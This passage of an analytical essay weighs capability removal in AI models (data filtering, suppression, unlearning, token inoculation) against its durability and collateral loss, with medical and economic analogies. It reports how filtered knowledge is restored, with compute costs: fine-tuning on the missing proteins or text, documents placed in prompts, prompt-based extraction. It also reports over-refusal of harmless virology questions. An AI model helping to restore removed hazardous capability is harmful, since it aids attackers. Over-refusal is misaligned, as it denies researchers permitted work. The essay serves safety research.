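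The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and rejected every flagged document. The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but did no better than chance on biology questions that they had to answer without seeing the options.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that, like RMU, scrambles activations when the target subject comes up. Circuit breaking lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions more than filtering did, but fine-tuning reversed the ranking, so scores measured before an attack did not predict which method would last. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, over ten times what the alternatives withstood. Circuit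 breaking also wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas the filtered models did not regain the knowledge.

Filtering did much less when the prompt contained the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard to answer from memory but easy with the summary of a scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

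Filtering detailed scientific knowledge out of training data has a much larger effect than earlier attempts to filter out toxic language, which had disappointing results. Rudeness and willingness to go along with a harmful request are tendencies that a model can pick up from almost any text, while detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that can be left out.

### Filtering tokens

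Dangerous knowledge can appear in a few sentences of an otherwise harmless document. A document filter has to either discard the whole document or keep the dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead had a classifier label every token. The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security.

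They then treated the labelled tokens in one of two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford's models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to contain any truly dangerous knowledge, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They compared each filtered model to unfiltered models trained with less computing. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained with token removal scored near chance on two medical exams, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size.

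The factor of 7,000 measures how much removal weakened the model's knowledge, not how hard that knowledge is to restore. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical articles, token removal took 13 times as much text to undo as RMU did, loss masking took 3 times as much, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Removal weakened the knowledge more in larger models, but those models also needed less text to recover it, relative to their pretraining compute.

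### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering only withholds text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used some of the withheld text to push the model away from the subject while it was still learning everything else. Medicine again stood in for a dangerous subject. Their method works as follows:

1. Rank all documents by medical content and remove the top ones, up to 20% of the tokens.
2. Set aside the most medical of these, amounting to 5% of the original tokens, for suppression.
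3. Pretrain the model on the remaining text in the usual way, adjusting the weights to lower its prediction error.
4. After every 50 ordinary steps, take one step on the set-aside documents in the opposite direction, so that the prediction error on them rises.

In simplified form, a suppression step changes the weights *θ* to

*θ* + *cη* × (the gradient of the prediction error on the set-aside documents)

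where *η* is the size of an ordinary step and *c* is the strength of the suppression. The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Ordinary training subtracts it and suppression adds it.

Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. In this comparison, they applied RMU to models already trained with document filtering.

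| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

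At the largest size, restoring the capability took about 20 times as much text after DETER as after document filtering. DETER raised the error on biology questions slightly more than document filtering did, but less than RMU or token filtering did.

It took very little text to undo either method. Training on roughly one novel's worth of medical text undid document filtering, and about twenty novels' worth undid DETER. DETER also became less durable relative to the amount of pretraining as models grew. Between the smallest and largest models, the text needed to undo it grew fivefold while the pretraining text grew ninefold, so the amount needed fell from about 0.017% of the pretraining text to about 0.010%.

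Glarou and Jaggi do not yet know why suppression works. The model may end up with less medical knowledge, or its weights may settle into a state from which medicine is harder to learn. The second kind of protection would be more fragile if an attacker found a better way to train the model. Suppression's lead over token filtering also narrowed with more fine-tuning, and by the end of the longest attacks, models from both methods answered medical questions about equally well.

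These figures are hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where document filtering withstood 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many as here. The difference is probably due in part to what each study counted as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer expert questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict medical prose as well as a small unfiltered model, which was not much better at it to begin with. Medicine also appears in far more ordinary writing than the biology of dangerous pathogens does, so a document filter leaves more of it in the training data. Durability figures are useful for ranking methods within one study, but they do not carry over to other subjects or tests.

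### Filtering viral proteins

Protein language models raise these concerns too. They learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Someone could use the same ability to design a more dangerous virus. Most of these models have open weights, and some developers already leave viral data out of their training.

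In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how much filtering the training data achieves. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained models of a widely used design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some models on all the available proteins and others on data that left out proteins from human-infecting viruses, proteins from all viruses that infect complex organisms, all viral proteins, or all viral proteins and their close relatives. For the largest size, they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the strictest filters.

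The models were tested on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, ranking mutations by their effect, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. On all three, filtering reduced ability mainly on viral proteins. For the mutation task, each model's score was its rank correlation with laboratory results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Growing from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196. The model trained without viral proteins gained only 0.071, or 36% as much, so the filter withheld more ability on viral proteins as the models grew. On other proteins, the two models gained almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231.

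The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. At 3 billion weights, filtering lowered the mutation score by 0.342 for the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. It lowered the score by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from filtering on this task. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, and a filter can only prevent ability that the data would otherwise have produced.

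Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Models of every size fully regained the ability to fill in hidden amino acids. At 3 billion weights, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), or 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip. At $4 an hour, that costs $47 to $79. Mutation scores recovered with less compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, although scores on a few laboratory tests stayed somewhat below the original level.

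| Weights in the model | Computing to restore the filling-in task |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |

These figures are for the group of viral proteins that was slowest to recover, which came mainly from viruses that infect bacteria. In the model with 650 million weights, recovery for the most worrying pathogens took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, which cost less than $6.

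The cost of restoring the ability rises faster than model size. Restoring it also took a larger share of the training data in larger models, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found in language models. Filtering creates a wider gap in larger models, and this outweighs their faster learning. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But even a thousandfold increase would bring it to less than $80,000, which a well-funded group could afford.

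They trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, so their estimates may change with longer training. ESM-2 is also weaker on viruses than other protein models. The costs leave out finding and preparing the data, which is a small omission for proteins because most of the sequences are public.

### From test results to *e*

Computing is cheap for attacks on language models too. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP benchmark cost over $200,000 to develop, and they think a dataset for restoring dangerous knowledge could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert work. Removal therefore lasts longest when the missing material is hard to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving some families of viruses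 out of the training data had little effect on models' performance on the others, and that the models did not readily make up for the gap using related data. So restricting access to a few sensitive datasets could make filtering more durable.

To turn these findings into *e*, a developer has to consider how people would try to misuse the model. If *w* is the share of the risk that comes from one kind of user and *e*ᵢ is the share of that user's risk that removal eliminates, then

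*e* = the sum of *w* × *e*ᵢ over all kinds of user

The numbers here are invented, for an open-weight model with filtered pretraining data.

| What the attacker does | Share of the risk | Share that filtering eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| Only asks questions | 60% | 80% |
| Supplies documents in the prompt | 25% | 30% |
| Fine-tunes the model on the missing subject | 15% | 5% |

This gives an *e* of 56%. Each group's share measures its part of the risk rather than its size, so a few skilled attackers can matter more than many curious people. If someone fine-tunes the model and publishes the result, people who would only have asked questions can use that copy instead. If this moves half of the first group's risk to the last group, *e* falls to 34%. In the earlier open-weight example, where the harm was 1,000 and the collateral loss 5, the threshold for removal then rises from 0.9% to 1.5%.

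For a hosted model, the last row matters less because attackers cannot access the weights. Hidden knowledge is still a concern. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people extracted harmful information from RMU models using only carefully written prompts.

How much a fall in test scores reduces risk depends on what limits the attacker. If an attack requires many separate pieces of knowledge, losing a third of them may stop it completely, but the same loss may change nothing if the attacker mainly lacks laboratory skill.

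### Could a more capable model work it out?

Removal might also fail without an attacker restoring the capability, if the model can work out the missing knowledge from what it did learn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has approved.

Whether a model can work out removed knowledge by reasoning depends on what was removed. Many laboratory details are arbitrary, such as which of several plausible conditions happens to work, and reasoning alone can't reveal them. But a model that understands general chemistry may be able to work out a reaction that follows from its principles. Deeb and Roger limit their definition of removal to facts that nobody could realistically guess, so a model could pass their removal test perfectly and still derive other dangerous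 facts from what it knows.

Some findings that look like derivation may have simpler causes. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, acquired some basic French. It learned this from French phrases scattered through those documents. Scale AI reports that biological models trained on filtered data, such as the DNA model Evo 2, may still hold harmful knowledge in their hidden layers, and that common techniques can recover it. That knowledge could come from dangerous sequences the filter missed or from harmless sequences that resemble dangerous ones.

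The protein study has more direct evidence. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, which any filter would allow. Its mutation score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. In a second set of tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. Part of the missing ability was therefore general skill at judging mutations, which the model could learn from non-viral proteins. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead.

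So far, filtering has become more effective as models grow, because a larger model would have learned more from the missing text. But a larger model can also infer more from the remaining text. If this second effect became the stronger one in very capable models, the benefit of filtering would first rise with size and then fall. The largest model in the filtering studies that give a size had 6.9 billion weights, and none of the studies reports testing a leading model that can reason at length before it answers.

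If models become able to re-derive the removed knowledge, that ability could appear suddenly. Suppose a task depends on ten missing pieces of knowledge and the model has the same independent chance of working out each one. If that chance is 50%, the model gets all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% it gets all ten about 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. Tests might show almost no danger until shortly before the model could do the whole task.

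A model is much more likely to complete a task if it can check each guess. If the task has ten pieces and the model has a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, its chance of completing the task is 0.1% with one try per piece. That rises to 73% if it can try each piece five times and recognise the right answer. In computer security, the model can often check a guess in seconds by running a program. In virology, a check may take weeks in a laboratory and require some of the hands-on skill that novices lack. Removal is therefore likely to last longer for virology than for hacking.

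A developer can look for early signs by giving filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes the same problems, with plenty of time to reason and the tools real users would have. If the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models starts to narrow as the models get larger, an estimate of *e* from smaller models will be too high for the next larger one.

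## Which useful functions are lost

The collateral loss, *C*, is easy to underestimate because people sometimes learn what a thing was for only after removing it. Surgeons often took out healthy ovaries and thymuses while operating on something else, and have had to reconsider doing so.

### Healthy ovaries

When surgeons performed a hysterectomy (removal of the womb), often for a condition that isn't cancer, they frequently also removed the ovaries to prevent ovarian cancer. But ovaries produce hormones, and losing them may increase the risk of heart disease and hip fracture.

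In 2005, Parker and colleagues used a Markov model to weigh these risks for women without a high risk of ovarian cancer. As Contemporary OB/GYN reports, they estimated that among women who had the operation between ages 50 and 54, 62.5% of those who kept their ovaries would live to 80, compared with 53.9% of those who had them removed, or about one extra death before 80 for every 12 women. In the model, keeping the ovaries was the better choice up to age 65.

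Data on real patients supported the same conclusion. The Nurses' Health Study followed 30,117 women for 28 years after a hysterectomy. Of those who had also had both ovaries removed, 16.8% died, compared with 13.3% of those who had kept them. Removal prevented only about 3 deaths from ovarian cancer per 1,000 women. An earlier analysis of the same study, *Ovarian conservation at the time of hysterectomy and long-term health outcomes*, found no age group in which women lived longer without their ovaries.

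However, these women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The raw death rate was 26% higher among women without ovaries, but only 13% higher once researchers adjusted for age and other known differences. Those differences therefore explain roughly half of the apparent harm, and unmeasured differences may explain some of the rest. *Removal of all ovarian tissue versus conserving ovarian tissue*, which used routine health records of premenopausal women, has a similar weakness. It found one extra death per 240 operations over ten years, but the difference in deaths appeared in the first year. That seems early for hormone loss to cause deaths, so some of the women who lost their ovaries may have been less healthy before surgery.

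*A Revised Markov Model Evaluating Oophorectomy at the Time of Hysterectomy* (2022) repeated the calculation with newer data. It no longer showed a loss for women aged 50 and over, of whom 66.9% would live to 80 without their ovaries and 66.4% with them. For younger women who took no estrogen afterwards, removal lowered the figure from 63.5% to 52.8%, though the estimate for removal could be anywhere from 41% to 60%. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Bayes Meets Markov* (2022), a note from the statisticians who supported the early work, points out the contrast with the 2005 model. Both teams used the same kind of model, so their results probably differ because they started from different published risks.

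Over 17 years, the estimated loss for women in their early fifties fell from almost nine percentage points to none. This matters a great deal to a woman with an average risk of ovarian cancer, who gains little from removal, but less to a BRCA carrier, who gains much more.

### The thymus in adults

The thymus is a small organ behind the breastbone that produces T cells, a type of immune cell. It shrinks after puberty and turns largely to fat. *Controversies and consensus on immune function and long-term health risks* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons came to regard it as redundant in adults and routinely removed it during heart operations to get better access to the heart.

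A 2023 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared 1,146 adults whose thymus had been removed with similar patients who had had other chest surgery. Within five years, 8.1% of the patients without a thymus had died, compared with 2.8% of the others, and 7.4% had developed cancer, compared with 3.7%. Researchers also tested the blood of 41 patients, on average 14 years after surgery, and found that those without a thymus had about a third as much of a marker of new T cells as the others.

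Detterbeck and Kaminski, in *Deep dive into the NEJM study suggesting health consequences after thymectomy*, accept that the blood tests showed weaker immune function, but question the choice of comparison patients, the way the researchers matched them, and the timing of the differences.

Most later studies have not found the extra deaths. In *Long‐Term Cancer and Mortality After Thymectomy*, Shelly, Ani and colleagues matched 398 patients without a thymus to 398 others. Over ten years, the patients without a thymus died at 0.78 times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.13, whereas the 2023 study had found a near-tripling. But the comparison patients had all had heart surgery, and their heart disease could have masked some harm from losing the thymus. A Finnish study that Zhao and colleagues cite avoids this problem by using patients who had general surgery,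 such as hernia repair, and it also found no significant difference in survival.

The 2023 estimate is probably much too high, but surgeons still have good reason to leave a healthy thymus alone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that losing it raises the five-year risk of death by one percentage point. The expected loss is one extra death per 500 patients over five years, which is a lot to accept for easier access to the heart. If the thymus contains a tumour, the benefit of removing it far outweighs this risk.

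The same reasoning applies to models. A developer who isn't sure whether anyone needs a capability should average *C* over the possibilities, as with *p*, instead of treating an unproven loss as zero.

### Replacing part of what is lost

Women who lose their ovaries before menopause can take hormones to replace some of what the ovaries produced. *Hormone replacement therapy and life expectancy after prophylactic oophorectomy* (2004) used a Markov model to calculate how this affects life expectancy in BRCA carriers. Taking hormones until age 50 changed it very little, by between −0.34 and +0.17 years. Taking them for life shortened it by 0.79 to 1.09 years, which offset only part of the gain from removing the ovaries. The paper therefore advises women to base decisions about short-term treatment mainly on quality of life, which it did not measure.

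If a substitute restores a share *s* of the lost function and causes a loss *m* of its own, the remaining collateral loss is

(1 − *s*)*C* + *m*

In the earlier open-weight example, *C* was 5 and the threshold for durable removal was 0.63%. A substitute that restores 60% of the function and has an *m* of 0.5 lowers the collateral loss to 2.5 and the threshold to 0.31%.

A substitute can also bring back part of the danger. Hormone treatment lengthened life by 0.39 to 0.79 years for carriers who had also had a mastectomy, probably because hormones can promote breast cancer and that risk is much smaller once the breasts are removed. Pasting the missing information into a filtered model's prompt helps a virologist and an attacker equally. Giving vetted users a fuller model is a better substitute because access depends on who is asking.

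### Why harmless knowledge goes too

Dangerous and harmless subjects overlap in the training text, so a filter that removes a paper on how a virus enters cells may also remove an explanation of how a drug blocks that entry.

The subjects can also overlap inside the model. Ronchetti (2026) gives several reasons in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject use the same technical words, and a model's early and middle layers process them similarly. Only the later layers clearly separate them. A network also stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the same units take part in many concepts.

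A simplified calculation shows why the closest subjects are damaged most. Suppose each concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and *ρ* is the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Erasing one direction shortens the other to √(1 − *ρ*²) of its length, a loss of 0.5% if *ρ* is 0.1 and 29% if *ρ* is 0.7. Unlearning can therefore leave knowledge of history and law almost untouched while badly damaging knowledge of harmless virology.

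Filtering avoids this kind of damage because there is nothing to erase. But the model also misses anything useful it would have learned from the discarded text. In the protein study, for example, the ability that filtered models lost on viral proteins would also be useful for designing vaccines.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that combining safety techniques can compound the loss of performance, so a developer should measure *C* on the finished model, with all safeguards in place.

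### How a small drop in a general score can be a large loss

The most common measure of collateral loss is a general benchmark, usually MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Some researchers measure the remaining abilities with MMLU alone. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), for example, tests new ways of unlearning dangerous knowledge and scores each one by multiplying the amount forgotten by the MMLU score, after correcting both for guessing.

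Virology makes up 166 of the MMLU questions, or 1.2%. If unlearning lowers a model's virology score from 55% to 37%, the model has lost 60% of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing. That drop lowers its overall score by only 0.2 points, which most readers would take for noise.

A developer who wants to know *C* should weight each loss by its value to the people who bear it:

*C* = the sum of *n* × *v* × *d* over all groups of users

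Here *n* is the number of people in the group, *v* is the value each person gets from the affected subject, and *d* is the share of that value each person loses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80% on MMLU and is worth $2 billion a year to its users. For 20,000 of them, who are infectious-disease researchers, its knowledge of virology is worth $10,000 each a year. If they lose 60% of that value, *C* is $120 million a year. If the model's MMLU score fell by about 0.2 points, someone who assumed that its value falls in proportion to the score would estimate a loss of about $5 million. The $120 million doesn't include the loss to patients who would have benefited from the research.

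A better test uses the harmless subject closest to the dangerous one. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) found that the unlearning method RMU lowered a 14-billion-weight model's average score on multiple-choice questions across a broad set of subjects from 79.7% to 72.7%. When the model had to write its own answers to harmless virology questions, its accuracy fell from 34.3% to 24.7%, a loss of 28% of its correct answers. Researchers would notice the loss most in this subject.

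The unlearned model also refused none of these questions, but it got more of them wrong. For a scientist this can be worse than a refusal, because after a refusal they at least know to look elsewhere.

### Testing harmful and harmless uses together

Even introductory virology may be too far from the dangerous material to show what a specialist loses. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) compares harmful and harmless uses of the same concept. It pairs 2,583 harmful answers from an existing dataset, covering 68 concepts such as encryption and social engineering, with harmless counterparts written by a language model.

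They fine-tuned models on both halves, then applied unlearning to the harmful half. A second language model scored how harmful the replies to harmful requests were and how helpful the replies to harmless ones were. Subtracting the harm score from the help score gives the "contextual separation". The results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, were:

| Training | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
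| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half, plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the harmful text less likely, removed nearly all of the harm but also most of the help. RMU had the best separation between help and harm of the four unlearning methods that Kale and Harris tried on this model, but it reached only half the separation of a model that had never trained on the harmful data.

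That is some evidence, but not proof, that leaving harmful material out causes less collateral loss than erasing it afterwards. All these models had already learned from ordinary web text, and Kale and Harris left out only fine-tuning data. They also excluded catastrophic subjects such as bioterrorism from their study. A method could separate the harmful answers from the harmless ones partly by style, because one language model wrote the harmful answers and a newer one wrote the harmless ones. Collateral loss may be smaller in larger models, since RMU's separation in the Qwen family rose from 0.26 at 3 billion weights to 0.53 at 32 billion.

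Ronchetti used these pairs to try to prevent the damage mathematically. The method, orthogonal boundary unlearning, runs harmless requests through a model and finds the main directions of its activations. It then allows unlearning to change only how the model responds to other directions. If the columns of *V* are the protected directions, the method multiplies every change to the weights, Δ*W*, by

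*P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ

The change has no effect on any activation *h* that lies entirely within the protected directions, because *Ph* is then zero. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, protecting 95% of the harmless activity took up only about 8% of the dimensions, which left most of them available for unlearning.

In one version of the method, the share of harmful requests that the model Qwen3.5-4B complied with fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while its "accuracy" on harmless requests, meaning the share it didn't refuse, stayed at 100%. This measure doesn't check whether the answers are correct. On another model, Granite-4.2-3B, it was above 99% even though the MMLU score fell from 52% to 32%. Since guessing would score 25%, the model had lost almost three quarters of its measured general knowledge.

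Qwen3.5-4B kept both its general knowledge and its dangerous knowledge. Its score on the computer-security questions of the WMDP benchmark fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing, and reports that whenever the WMDP score fell substantially, the MMLU score fell too. Ronchetti therefore found no way to erase much of the dangerous knowledge without a substantial loss elsewhere.

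### Does a model need dangerous knowledge to refuse well?

Lee and colleagues would rather keep the dangerous knowledge. Their method, token inoculation, attaches it to a secret marker:

1. Insert the marker before each hazardous sentence in a set of texts, and continue pretraining the model on them.
2. Fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent.
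3. Serve the model without ever supplying the marker.

The 14-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because the model refused most of them. Its average on the broader set of subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals alone lowered the WMDP score further, to 1.9%, but the average dropped to 47.9% because the model also refused many harmless questions.

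The loss was smaller than with the other methods, but a virologist would still notice it. The model refused 30% of harmless virology questions when it had to write its own answers, compared with 48% after refusal training alone. Token inoculation also does not remove the capability. Lee and colleagues designed it for hosted models and did not consider attackers who have the weights.

They also make the broader claim that a model needs exposure to hazardous material to refuse precisely, and that reducing this exposure can make it less safe. If true, this would count against filtering. They cite three studies, but none tests whether a model has to know detailed virology to tell a dangerous question from a harmless one. At least two are about toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* covers the effects of filtering toxic text, among other things. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*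 found that models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to control afterwards. The third, *Safety Pretraining*, is about making models behave safely in general.

In their own experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data for hazardous questions from 30% to 100%, and measured how well each model confined its refusals to those questions. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs (1 would be a perfect match). This supports the claim for models that have already learned the subject. But teaching a model wrong answers is different from never teaching it the subject, and the experiment did not include a filtered model.

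A filtered model has less need to refuse precisely. It can try to answer every virology question and will fail on the dangerous ones because it doesn't know the answers. In the ConceptGuard results, the model that never trained on the harmful half had the best separation without any refusal training. The argument that filtering removes a useful ability to recognise danger is more persuasive when a user puts a dangerous document in the prompt, because the filtered model may then be able to use the information without recognising why it should refuse.

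### What defenders lose

Removing dual-use knowledge from a model also makes it unavailable to people who work to prevent the same harm, such as those who patch software or design vaccines. There seems to be no good measurement of how much this slows their work, so the size of the loss is mostly guesswork.

The loss is likely to be especially large in computer security, because defenders who find a flaw can fix it permanently. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws and a model can find 60 of them. If the program's maintainers use the model first and fix all 60, an attacker with an equally good model finds nothing new. If the maintainers' model lacks the skill but the attacker's model has it, the attacker can exploit all 60. Removing the skill from one company's models could therefore increase harm, particularly if defenders follow the rules about which models they may use and attackers do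 not.

Removal could still help until the maintainers have fixed the flaws, so it makes sense to give the skill to defenders before everyone else.

The case for removal is stronger in biology, because people can't patch a human body the way they patch a program. Understanding how a virus could become more dangerous doesn't protect anyone until someone has developed and distributed a vaccine, which takes months at best. An attacker may be able to use the same knowledge much sooner.

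This benefit has to be weighed against *q*, the amount by which removal raises the chance that a natural epidemic goes unchecked. Suppose that there is a 2% chance of a severe natural epidemic over two years, and that researchers with a fuller model would stop one in fifty of those that would otherwise spread unchecked. Then *q* is 0.04 percentage points. In the hypothetical chain of estimates for *p*, the middle guess was 0.09% and the average was about 0.5%. If removal eliminates 56% of the risk, it lowers the chance of a deliberate epidemic of the same size by 0.05 points using the middle guess, or 0.28 points using the average. Both reductions are larger than *q*, but the first is only slightly larger. If researchers could stop one natural epidemic in ten, *q* would be 0.2 points, and keeping the knowledge would be better under the middle guess.

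### Who should have to make the case

When nobody can measure *C* well, much depends on the developer's default. Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, has proposed that models should know only what their task needs, so anyone who wants a model to know virology would have to give a reason. Developers usually train on nearly everything and ask for a reason only when someone wants to remove a subject.

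The main argument for narrow models is that developers can't foresee every dangerous use. A model that knows little beyond its task lacks even the dangerous abilities that nobody thought to put on a list of forbidden subjects. Many products would lose almost nothing useful, since a bank's customer-service assistant, for example, doesn't need virology. If the collateral loss in the open-weight example were 0.05 instead of 5, the threshold would fall from 0.63% to about 0.006%, and even a remote risk would justify removal.

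The opposing view is that general-purpose models are valuable because they can help with tasks that no developer could list in advance. These tasks often cross subjects. For example, a lawyer may need to understand a vaccine patent, and a hospital administrator may need to plan for an outbreak. Lee and colleagues object to filtering partly because it permanently removes content that may have legitimate uses. Training and maintaining a separate model for every task would also be expensive.

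One side worries about unforeseen harms and the other about losing unforeseen benefits. The history of the thymus supports the second concern, because surgeons assumed that an organ with no obvious purpose had none. But their patients lost the organ altogether, whereas people who use a narrow model can still use a different one for everything else. Casper's default therefore seems right for a model with one well-defined task. For a general-purpose model, it would mean discarding a great deal of useful knowledge to avoid mostly minor risks, so anyone who wants a subject removed should have to show that it is dangerous. Less evidence should be required when the possible harm is an epidemic than when it is an ordinary crime.

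Developers can also replace some of this argument with data from a hosted model's records, which can show how many people ask about a subject and for what kind of work. This gives a rough value for *n* in the formula for *C*. The records are less useful for rare but important needs. For example, a model's knowledge of an obscure family of viruses may look worthless in the records until one of those viruses starts to spread.

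## Whether the removal can be undone

A developer who removes knowledge of virology from a model may later find that the danger was small, or that researchers need the knowledge to fight a new outbreak. A mistaken decision to remove a capability or leave it in matters less if the developer can reverse it.

### Option value

Economists worked out how to account for whether a decision can be undone while studying whether to build on wild land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary expected-value calculation is biased towards building. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument with two periods. An owner can build now, or leave the land wild and decide in the second period. Building is permanent, and by the second period people will know more about what the wild land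 is worth.

Let *B*₀ be the second-period benefit of leaving the land wild and *B*₁ the benefit of having built on it. An ordinary calculation averages each benefit and picks the larger average. An owner who waits can instead see the facts and then pick the larger benefit. The gain from doing so is the option value:

option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

Here E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The option value is never negative, because an owner who knows the facts can always make the same choice as one who doesn't. It is zero if nothing the owner could learn would change the choice.

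Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, calculated the option value of preserving land in a partly hypothetical case, a mountain habitat in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. Breeders might use the plant to create corn that regrows every year. With the assumed figures, the expected future benefit was $3.1 billion from developing the land and $763 million from preserving it. Preservation still had an option value of $328 million, so developing the land immediately made sense only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $328 million. Irreversibility therefore counts against development, but large enough benefits can outweigh it.

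### A two-period example

The numbers in this example are invented. A capability is worth 6 per period to its users. It has a 10% chance of being hazardous, in which case it causes 100 in damage in every period it is available. The developer learns whether it is hazardous after the first period.

| Policy | Expected loss, first period | Expected loss, second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it with no way to withdraw it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
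| Remove it permanently | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Release it, then remove it if it is hazardous | 10 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| Remove it, then restore it if it is safe | 6 | 0.6 | 6.6 |

The 0.6 is the 10% chance that the capability proves hazardous, multiplied by the 6 that users lose without it.

Releasing the capability first loses 10.6, which is 1.4 less than permanent removal, because the developer will know the truth by the second period. A developer who ignored this chance to learn would plan to remove the capability in the second period anyway, because 6 is less than 10. Releasing it first would then seem to lose 16, or 4 more than permanent removal. The difference between 16 and 10.6 is the option value, 5.4. Reversible removal has the same option value and also avoids the danger in the first period.

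If *p* is the probability that the capability is hazardous, *D* the damage per period and *v* the value per period, the four totals are 2*pD*, 2*v*, *p*(*D* + *v*) and *v*(1 + *p*). Permanent removal is better than waiting if *p* is above 2*v*/(*D* + *v*), or 11.3%. Reversible removal is better than waiting if *p* is above *v*/*D*, or 6%. Being able to restore a capability is therefore a reason to remove it sooner. If the release is irrevocable, as with open weights, holding the capability back for one period is worthwhile if *p* is above *v*/(2*D* − *v*), or 3.1%.

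### Learning while the capability is absent

The total of 6.6 assumes that the developer can find out whether the capability is hazardous without releasing it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. Biologists can study the plants on a piece of land without anyone building there, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. The second case is dependent learning, which strengthens the argument for at least some development.

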